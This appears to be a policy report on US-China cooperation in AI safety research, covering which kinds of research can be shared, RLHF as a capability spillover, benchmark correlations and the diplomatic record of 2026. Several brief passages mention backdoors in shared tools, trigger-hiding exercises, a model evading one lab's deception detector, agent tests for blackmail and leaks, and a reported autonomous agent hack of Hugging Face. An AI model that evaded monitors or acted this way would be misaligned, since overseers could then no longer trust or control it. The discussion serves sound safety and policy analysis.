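None of these studies tests whether studying a danger together, early, makes rivals more careful later. An experiment could do so by combining the race with the threshold game. Two players would compete for a prize, and both would lose heavily if either of them went past a hidden danger point. Before the race, each pair would learn about that point in one of four ways:

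- Each player runs tests alone and keeps the results.
- Each runs tests alone and may publish the results, truthfully or not.
- The two choose the tests together, see the results together and can talk.
- The experimenter shows both players all the results, and they have no contact.

Every pair would get the same number of tests, but half the pairs would get them before finding out whose company was faster, and half afterwards. Threshold games with warnings already exist, as in *Threshold uncertainty, early-warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, so researchers would not have to invent a way of presenting the evidence. They should also ask players what they expect the rival to do, because joint research could change those expectations without changing anyone's view of the danger.

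Such an experiment would be cheap. If joint research had as large an effect as communication does on average, about 75 pairs in each of the eight versions would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Paying these 1,200 people the race experiment's maximum of £7 each would cost £8,400. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people. Another version could let the tests also speed up the players' companies, to see whether players use what they learn to improve safety or to win. Repeating the experiment with officials and AI researchers from rival countries would cost more and be harder to arrange, but the argument is about how those people behave.

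It would be most useful to compare the last two ways of learning. If pairs that got the results from the experimenter were as careful as pairs that had run the tests together, a trusted third party could provide most of the benefit without rivals having to let each other into their laboratories.

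## Which safety research can be shared without strengthening a rival

A government may accept that joint research would make a race less dangerous and still forbid it, for fear that its researchers would teach a rival how to build better AI. Whether they would depends a lot on what they study. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety research in April 2025, looking for four risks:

- *Capability gains for everyone.* A method that makes AI safer may also make it stronger or easier to deploy, and a state that wanted those gains for itself would regret sharing them.
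- *Gains for the rival in particular.* The rival may apply the results better, or pick up knowledge and computing power that it lacked.
- *Exposed secrets.* To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers have to know how those networks work.
- *Openings for harm.* A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software, or misuse shared computers.

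Universities already check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and American companies report some foreign investments to a government committee. But few of these rules account for what a particular kind of AI research could give away. The paper's ratings are an attempt to assess that.

| Area | Capability gains for everyone | Gains for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
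| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

### Verification and protocols

Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It is a good candidate for sharing because checking a claim reveals less than an open-ended investigation. An inspector can ask whether a developer used a dataset that both sides already know about and learn only yes or no, whereas asking what data went into the model may reveal how the developer works. The parties can agree on the questions in advance, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory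 with sensors of a fixed resolution.

Cooperating on verification tools still carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre would see its chips and security systems, and the designers of a monitoring device may need to know a chip in detail, though devices that work with any chip would avoid part of this problem. A partner could also build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, though they expect some backdoors to be much harder to spot than others.

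Verification is also the area where rivals have the best reason to work together, since neither side is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone. The American and Soviet teams of 1988 had the same reason to bring their own instruments. But much of the research is at an early stage. In 2025, methods for proving mathematically that an AI system meets a specification did not work on language models, and methods for monitoring computing power were new.

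Protocols are written procedures and standards. They might define an AI incident, set the point at which a model is too dangerous to release, or describe how to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. They get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly contain common knowledge. The main danger is political, since states sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example from telecommunications but consider such misuse the exception.

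Protocols are safe to share because they transfer little new knowledge, but the *shared picture* step requires rivals to learn something new. Two governments could agree on what counts as an incident and still disagree completely about whether AI might escape human control. This is less of a problem for verification, because its main use is to check promises.

### Infrastructure and evaluations

Infrastructure means the software and computers that researchers use. Sharing general testing software, such as the British AI Safety Institute's Inspect, reveals very little. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier, because a partner could use it to build something harmful. But partners could see some of what the others ran on it, so a secret project would be easier to hide elsewhere.

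Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, which is what two worried governments would most like to know. They are also harder to share, because testers looking for dangerous abilities have to get the best performance they can out of a model, and their methods work just as well for ordinary users. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later added this to some models' standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

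The risk of sharing also depends on the subject. A joint test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may require knowledge that states keep secret, but a test for biased or false answers does not. Partners who test each other's models directly also gain access that they could abuse, though Bucknall and colleagues think the other partner would probably notice.

All these ratings come from argument rather than measurement of the risks, and the paper deliberately left the benefits for later work. A government that relied on the ratings alone would start with protocols, which may be the least informative thing to work on. The paper also does not rate research into training methods, where the danger of helping a rival is probably greatest.

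### A safety method that made a better product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of capability spillover, a gain in AI performance that is a side effect of safety research. A language model trained only to predict text will continue a passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions more reliably.

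Forty contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model trained on 33,000 prompts learned to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 trained on 31,000 more prompts, with the second model's score as its reward.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. On tasks that required it to use only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

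InstructGPT was also far more useful. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Standard tests would not have shown this gain. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some of them, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until the team mixed some of the original training text back into its training. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". So a method can slightly lower test scores and still remove the main obstacle to selling a product. RLHF has since become routine, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, presents it as a normal part of turning a language model into an assistant.

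People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post that defends the work, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion. A defender answered that an increase of 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra investment did three to five times as much harm as the average dollar, because more of it went straight into AGI research. That would raise the defender's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

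They also disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. The defender thought that imitating good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, while the critic doubted that it would have produced a product worth selling. Both were guessing and had a stake in the answer. But the question matters because sharing a method strengthens a rival only by saving it the time it would have needed to find the method alone.

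The critic and the defender were estimating the effect on AI as a whole, but a government worries more about how much a rival gains. Once OpenAI had published the method, a developer that was behind could copy it without paying for the research. Even if the field as a whole gained only a few weeks, that developer might have gained much more.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

One way to look for spillovers is to check which safety scores improve whenever models get stronger. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the differences between the models' results. Then they compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability score, on a scale from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (the same order).

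| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising very strong AI) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −67% |
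| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by building a stronger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

The correlation may exist only because capability raises the safety score, so it does not prove that work on the benchmarks in the top rows makes models stronger. But those benchmarks would be a risky common goal for rivals. If two countries agreed to improve their scores on one of them, the simplest way to comply would be to race to build more capable models.

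The choice of formula can make the difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is the squared calibration error plus a second term,

p × (1 − p),

where *p* is how often the model is right. Take one model that is right 60% of the time and says so, and another that is right 90% of the time and says so. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. The better score comes entirely from knowing more. In the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error on its own had a correlation of only 20%. Rivals could safely agree to reduce calibration error.

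Research with a low or negative correlation can still be unsafe to share. Methods for removing knowledge about weapons from a model are unlikely to make a rival's AI stronger, but testing them thoroughly takes expertise in the subjects that governments guard most closely.

#### Newer models and AI agents

The pattern still held when *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, and the overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024. In one widely used bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but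 so may one that reasons badly, and accuracy on this test followed reasoning scores more closely than scores on other bias tests.

Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a problem separate from how capable a model is. Sharing research on how models can better distinguish the two should therefore do less to improve a rival's capabilities than sharing research on truthfulness, for example.

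There is some sign that the safety of AI agents, which act through software tools, can vary separately from their capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a measure of general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 when the comparison was extended to 40. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their general knowledge was similar.

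Some developers may train their agents in ways that make them safer without making them more capable. If so, those methods are the most worth sharing. The samples are too small to be sure, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

They also found a more basic problem, that different agent-safety tests rated different models as safest. On one test, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored higher than five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe behaviour from unsafe to some extent. Rivals who want to compare results should probably check their tests together first.

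### Kinds of openness

Developers can be open about some things and secret about others. Bostrom's 2017 warning that openness could make the race too close for safety was mainly about sharing science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to skip a safeguard that takes six months to add or makes the system run a hundred times slower.

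He saw no such problem with openness about safety methods and risks, as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders may even help more with safety than with performance, because a team soon notices when its AI performs badly but can fool itself about safety for a long time.

Being open about goals and about who controls a project should also help, because a competitor that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to hurry. Bostrom suggested that developers own stock in one another to make that expectation credible. He thought openness about capabilities could be good or bad overall, because it helps governments prepare and supervise but may also intensify the race.

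His advice on science and code depends on timing. If the dangerous stage is far off, anything published now will have spread by then anyway, so a developer can publish early and stop later. But a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not promised anyone a share of the results. Early openness may build some familiarity between rivals, but it gives them little assurance about the end of the race. Early openness is also less clearly harmless in late 2026 than it was in 2017, since today's methods may well be in use when the dangerous stage arrives.

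Bostrom noticed that sharing code also carries a less obvious risk, because developers may all inherit the same flaw. The same could happen with shared safety methods. If every laboratory relied on one method for detecting deception, a model that learned to evade it at one laboratory could probably evade it at all of them.

### The security case against joint research

A sceptical defence official could accept all these distinctions and still object that reliability is the part of the weapon the rival still lacks. Armies hesitate to use AI they cannot control, so research on control removes one of the main obstacles to using AI in war. Stafford and colleagues had the same worry about autonomous weapons. By sharing the research, the leader would also give up some of the lead that lets it be careful, and it could not take the knowledge back if relations got worse.

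It is also impossible to be sure which research will become sensitive later. Bucknall and colleagues admit that rules which seem adequate for a harmless technology may become inadequate once it is strategic. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which advanced AI research everywhere. The laboratory benefited Microsoft and many other developers, but it also benefited the Chinese AI industry, and probably nobody weighed these effects in 1998.

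The risk of strengthening a rival is a strong reason not to share training methods, but a much weaker reason not to share verification tools, because a device that shows how much computing power a data centre has used does not make anyone's weapons more reliable. The leader also benefits if a rival's AI is less likely to go out of control, which this argument ignores. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead does no harm if enmity falls in proportion, though nobody knows whether a real programme could achieve that.

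#### Safeguards

It would be safer to share methods for checking a model and hold back those for training it or drawing out its best performance. The usual reply to the critics is to share methods and keep models, training data and test results private, but those methods would include ones that can strengthen a rival, such as RLHF and telling models to think step by step. Tests of the most dangerous abilities would still need separate treatment, since a rival could use them as targets.

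When tests are too sensitive to share, a neutral host could run one side's tests on the other side's model, so that neither side had to give the other its questions or its model. Early trials suggest that secure computing environments can keep test data private. The result would still reveal something about how advanced the model is, as public warnings do, so the host might report only whether the model had passed an agreed danger threshold. Both governments would have to trust the host, which would be a target for intelligence services.

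Staged disclosure is easier to arrange. The partners could begin with methods that are already public and models that their developers have replaced, and move on to more sensitive work only if both kept to the rules. An old model gives away less about current research. But a new danger would appear first in the newest models, which the partners would not be discussing, so they would need to agree in advance on an exception for urgent warnings.

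Rivals could also work on test problems that don't expose anyone's best system. One team might take a public model, or train a small one, and hide a trigger in it that makes it misbehave. The other team would try to find the trigger, and then they would swap roles. Both would learn how far to trust their detection methods. Such work need not take much computing power. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on advanced chips for their whole comparison, and they published the results for anyone to use. The weakness of such tests is that a small model may not fail in the same way as a frontier one.

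The table's risk ratings for verification, protocols, clusters and weapons tests broadly follow Bucknall and colleagues. The middle column is a rough estimate, because nobody has measured how useful any of this research would be to two rivals.

| Type of research | Usefulness to both sides | Risk to the sharer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of computing use and other claims | High, because agreements depend on it | Low, if it does not require secret details of chips |
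| Protocols and incident reporting | Moderate | Low |
| Test problems on public or small models | Moderate, if the lessons carry over to frontier models | Low |
| Tests of refusal and calibration | Moderate | Low |
| Shared computing cluster | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tests for weapons and hacking abilities | High | Moderate, and lower with a neutral host |
| Training methods that improve behaviour | High | High, if they also make models more useful |

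## Cooperation between states today

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI, made two pledges about its military use and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. In November 2026 an American official said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the exchange has begun, and there is no public sign that they are doing safety research together. Governments on better terms with each other have tested models jointly.

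### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | What the two governments did | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Met in Geneva to discuss AI risks | Talk |
| November 2024 | Agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons | Pledge |
| May 2026 | Agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI | Agreement to talk |
| September 2026 | Held a first session on AI during trade talks in New York | Talk |
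| September 2026 | Agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | Agreement to exchange warnings |
| November 2026 | Agreed in Shenzhen, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions | Pledge |

Little came of the Geneva talks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the Americans to lift their export controls. In Haas's theory, experts can bring governments together only if those on both sides explain a problem in the same way, but the Geneva delegations were trying to solve different problems.

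That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risks until 2026, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week.

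The two sides described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Chinese ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Rivals can more easily agree to keep dangerous tools away from third parties, because neither has to slow down. But that aim does not address the danger that matters most to the argument for joint research, which is what the two countries' own developers might build in a hurry.

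Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade talks, which also cover tariffs and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

This arrangement brings AI to senior officials who meet often, but it also makes the dialogue depend on the trade talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Officials who bargain over tariffs and chips may also be tempted to bargain over safety.

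Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later in September. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it artificial intelligence throughout its announcement of the same agreement, *Urgent* (2026), and said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November.

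#### Whether testing methods have changed hands

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be the first known exchange of safety methods between the two governments. But on the same day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the two sides had talked at a technical level and heard each other's perspectives, and that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

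A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the November round was still to come. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have reported a separate meeting of the dialogue by early December. The two sides may have held one without announcing it, as technical experts often do.

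Even a successful exchange of "best practices" could provide little of use. The term might mean unpublished ways of catching a model that behaves well only when tested, or documents that anyone can already download. Only the unpublished methods would make it noticeably easier for the side receiving them to be cautious.

#### The pledge on military decisions

Bessent described the main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting on television the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". These two versions of the result differ, because a drone that chooses its own target would break the first but might not break the second.

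Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. It would be very hard to check, because nobody outside an army can easily tell whether a person or a program made a decision. It also requires little of either government, since generals have their own reasons to dislike weapons that start battles without their approval. Greenwood's complaint that nuclear arms control never stopped the United States from doing anything it wanted to do may well apply here.

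Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has proposed expanding the earlier nuclear pledge, according to the May newsletter. Other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, would join, and the United States and China would work out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to forbid. Their experts would then need to discuss how such systems fail, which would be much closer to joint research than anything the two countries have done so far.

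### A channel for accidents

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether the US government was behind the attack.

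An invented example shows what a warning could achieve. Suppose that China discovers an intrusion by American AI agents and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If it was an accident, there is an 80% chance that Washington will say so through the channel. If it was an attack, there is a 20% chance that Washington will pretend it was an accident. Then

chance of an attack, given a warning = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

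chance of an attack, given silence = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

A warning calms China considerably, but silence now looks worse than it would have without a channel, when China's estimate would have stayed at 50%. This is a problem if the American government doesn't know about the accident. If companies hide half their accidents from Washington, and China knows it, the chance of a warning after an accident falls to 40%. China's estimate then becomes 33% after a warning and 57% after silence, so it learns much less from the channel.

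So the channel needs the companies, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say private-sector involvement is still missing. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

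Earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun still thinks the AI channel is worth having, because it requires no strategic trust, only that the two sides accept that both are vulnerable. He would start with named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way of classifying incidents. These fall under what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, a low-risk kind of cooperation.

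An alert can also reveal how capable a company's AI model is, which is the drawback described in Ding's model, and here the information goes directly to the rival. This hardly matters when an accident has already reached the other country's computers, because that country can see what the AI model did. But it could easily be a reason not to report a near miss inside a laboratory, and near misses are what two countries would most need to share to learn from each other before a disaster.

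### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US commerce department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power abroad. The United States had already banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres in third countries must now identify their users if they serve companies from China, Russia and some other states. Sellers also face new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

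Bessent saw no contradiction between the controls and the talks. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, he could be right, unless the controls raise enmity enough to cancel the benefit of the lead. Chinese officials have objected to measures that restrict their country's ability to catch up, and they had come to Geneva to discuss those measures.

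The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the rule, so China was at least willing to keep talking. Spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive did not stop it either. China's foreign ministry rejected the allegations, and Bessent said they did not come up. In 1999, espionage allegations ended contacts between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories. This time there were no laboratory contacts to end, and critics have a harder time shutting down talks between presidents than a scientific programme.

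Critics of engagement also have some evidence. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. If so, the wish for good relations had already weakened a control meant to protect the American lead.

Some people favour a "chips for safety" deal, discussed by the Carnegie Endowment, in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety. This looks like the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, except that the laggard in the model stops competing, and nobody expects China to do that. The offer may also be becoming less attractive to China. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy with a licence, because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which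 he thinks is many years behind.

### Supporters and sceptics

American supporters' case for the dialogue depends little on trust. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former officials argue that the talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That argument may persuade hawks in Congress, but it would also give a Chinese security official a reason to keep the country's best technical people out of the talks, just as the Soviet Union had reason to fear a survey of its uranium in 1946.

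Chinese supporters of cooperation tend to want narrow agreements. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposes exchanges on how to evaluate models, agreed terminology, and exercises in which the two countries work through an AI crisis together or in parallel. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, would include model testing and incident reporting, but only if both sides contribute equally. She says China would not join risk assessments that the United States alone had defined. This condition seems reasonable, and it favours designing tests jointly over one side handing its tests to the other.

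Sceptics point to the two countries' actions outside the talks. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considers the alert system useful and achievable, but expects it to change little about the competition because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

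The extent of the race is also in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear bent on getting to superintelligence first. It cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story of such a race, and it notes that a government determined to win would not have allowed some H200 sales, as Washington did. If this is right, talks have a better chance than the race models suggest, and the greatest danger is that China comes to believe the American story and acts on it. However, the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that public behaviour is weak evidence of secret plans.

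### What larger groups of countries have produced

The most thorough joint work between governments has not included China. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other governments launched a network of their AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test and study AI models. The network's members ran three joint tests over the following months.

| Joint test | What the institutes did | What they learned |
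|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages | Small differences in method changed the results |
| Early 2025 | Members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two public models in ten languages, covering crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to get round refusals | Safeguards varied between languages, and AI graders were not equally reliable in all of them |
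| Mid-2025 | Members tested AI agents for leaks, fraud and hacking ability | The exercise was mainly about how to run such tests, since the field was so new |

These tests are collaboration in the strict sense. Their findings are modest, but the first is important for rivals. If friendly institutes can get different scores for the same model because they set up the test differently, two suspicious governments could too, and each might conclude that the other was lying. American and Soviet seismologists disagreed over method in much the same way in 1959.

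The languages in the second test included Mandarin and Cantonese, though China was not a member of the network. China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Inviting China to repeat one of the published tests would be a low-effort way to begin cooperating.

China does take part in broader and looser efforts. In November 2023, at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain, it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. It was also one of some 30 countries that nominated experts to the panel advising on the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. About 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report. It reviews existing evidence on what AI can do and how it might go wrong, and makes no policy recommendations.

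Scientists from both countries also meet as individuals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Western and Chinese researchers since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which came out of a conference with participants from American companies and Chinese universities, lists research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes other ongoing unofficial talks at think tanks and universities.

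These efforts have produced more shared documents than shared experiments, but documents can reach readers far away. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay arguing that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Its evidence included the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the newsletter on the Beijing summit. Ding worried that the warning about Mythos would make rivals speed up. The Chinese analysts instead cited the model as a reason for the two countries to manage the risk, though nobody outside China knows whether others there read it as a reason to catch up.

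### Do research ties improve relations?

American and Chinese researchers have worked together far more than their governments have. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with authors from both countries had roughly quadrupled since 2010. It was about two and a half times the number for Britain and China, the next pair. By 2021, however, growth had slowed to 2% a year.

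The numbers are smaller for AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022. Around 40% had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors, so at most 12% had both. If papers with American authors were just as likely as other papers to have Chinese authors, about 5% (0.40 × 0.12) would have had both. That figure is only a benchmark, and the counts include many papers on everyday reliability that have little to do with the dangers governments discuss.

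Relations between the United States and China got much worse even as their researchers published more papers together. The United States started a trade war in 2018 and imposed broad export controls on AI chips in 2022. Relations might have been even worse without the scientific ties, but that decade is evidence against the view that joint papers prevent rivalry.

The evidence for an effect in the other direction is stronger. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US justice department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics, often over undisclosed Chinese funding or posts. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Aghion and colleagues found that after the campaign began, the average quality of publications by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans fell relative to that of Chinese researchers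 who had worked with Europeans.

American science suffered as well. Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and found that American scientists who had collaborated with China went on to be less productive than those who had collaborated with other countries. In a survey by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

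These studies show fairly well that governments can damage research ties quickly, but none is about AI safety, and none tests whether such ties make governments more cooperative. A joint programme on AI safety would need some protection from such damage, such as written approval from both governments and a clear list of permitted subjects. China's nuclear scientists wanted a similar written assurance before they would resume work with Los Alamos.

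### A joint laboratory

Some advocates of cooperation go further and want the United States and China to set up a joint AI safety laboratory. The strongest reason for one comes from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which argues that joint safety research might succeed even if treaties fail, because whoever builds superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. Neither side would have to promise to stop building it or trust the other to stop. But joint research is also harder to arrange during a race, which is when the case for it is strongest.

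The practical obstacles to cooperation have grown. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Singapore would be an obvious neutral host for joint work, but under the chip rule of November 2026 sellers face extra licence requirements for Singapore and four other countries, and a data centre operator there would have to tell the American government that Chinese researchers were using the facility.

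A joint US-Chinese laboratory that trained its own frontier models is not feasible for now. One that only tested public models from both countries would need far less computing power, and a university could afford it. US officials would still worry about what Chinese visitors might learn, as they did at Los Alamos.

Two teams, one in each country, could start by running the same test, comparing results and trying to explain the differences. That would take a few months and would show whether either government was willing to let its experts speak freely. If the teams disagreed along national lines, as the seismologists did, it would be much better to find out while testing a small public model. Starting with a joint laboratory would probably be a mistake. If the two governments cannot say whether a November meeting took place, they are unlikely to agree on who should direct it.

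### How the record compares with the five steps

The *shared picture* step has some support, in that Chinese and American experts now cite the same reports and worry about some of the same dangers, mostly because they read each other's work and meet occasionally. The American and Chinese publics differ more. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question was about everyday products, and the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, so the survey is weak evidence about views of catastrophe. It does suggest that the two governments face different pressures at home.

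There is no evidence yet on whether sharing safety methods between the two countries would make caution less expensive for developers, because the countries are not known to have exchanged any. The closest example is the network of safety institutes, whose members translated 6,000 prompts into other languages so that others could test models in those languages at lower cost. Nobody seems to have checked whether any developer took more care as a result.

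The evidence on *working ties* is mixed. The unofficial meetings continued during the two years when the governments did not talk, and Chinese scholars were proposing a way to communicate about AI incidents four months before Trump and Xi agreed on one. But Bessent says the United States proposed the alert system, and the two presidents restarted the dialogue for their own reasons. As with the test ban, scientists seem to have had ideas ready for leaders who had already decided to make a deal.

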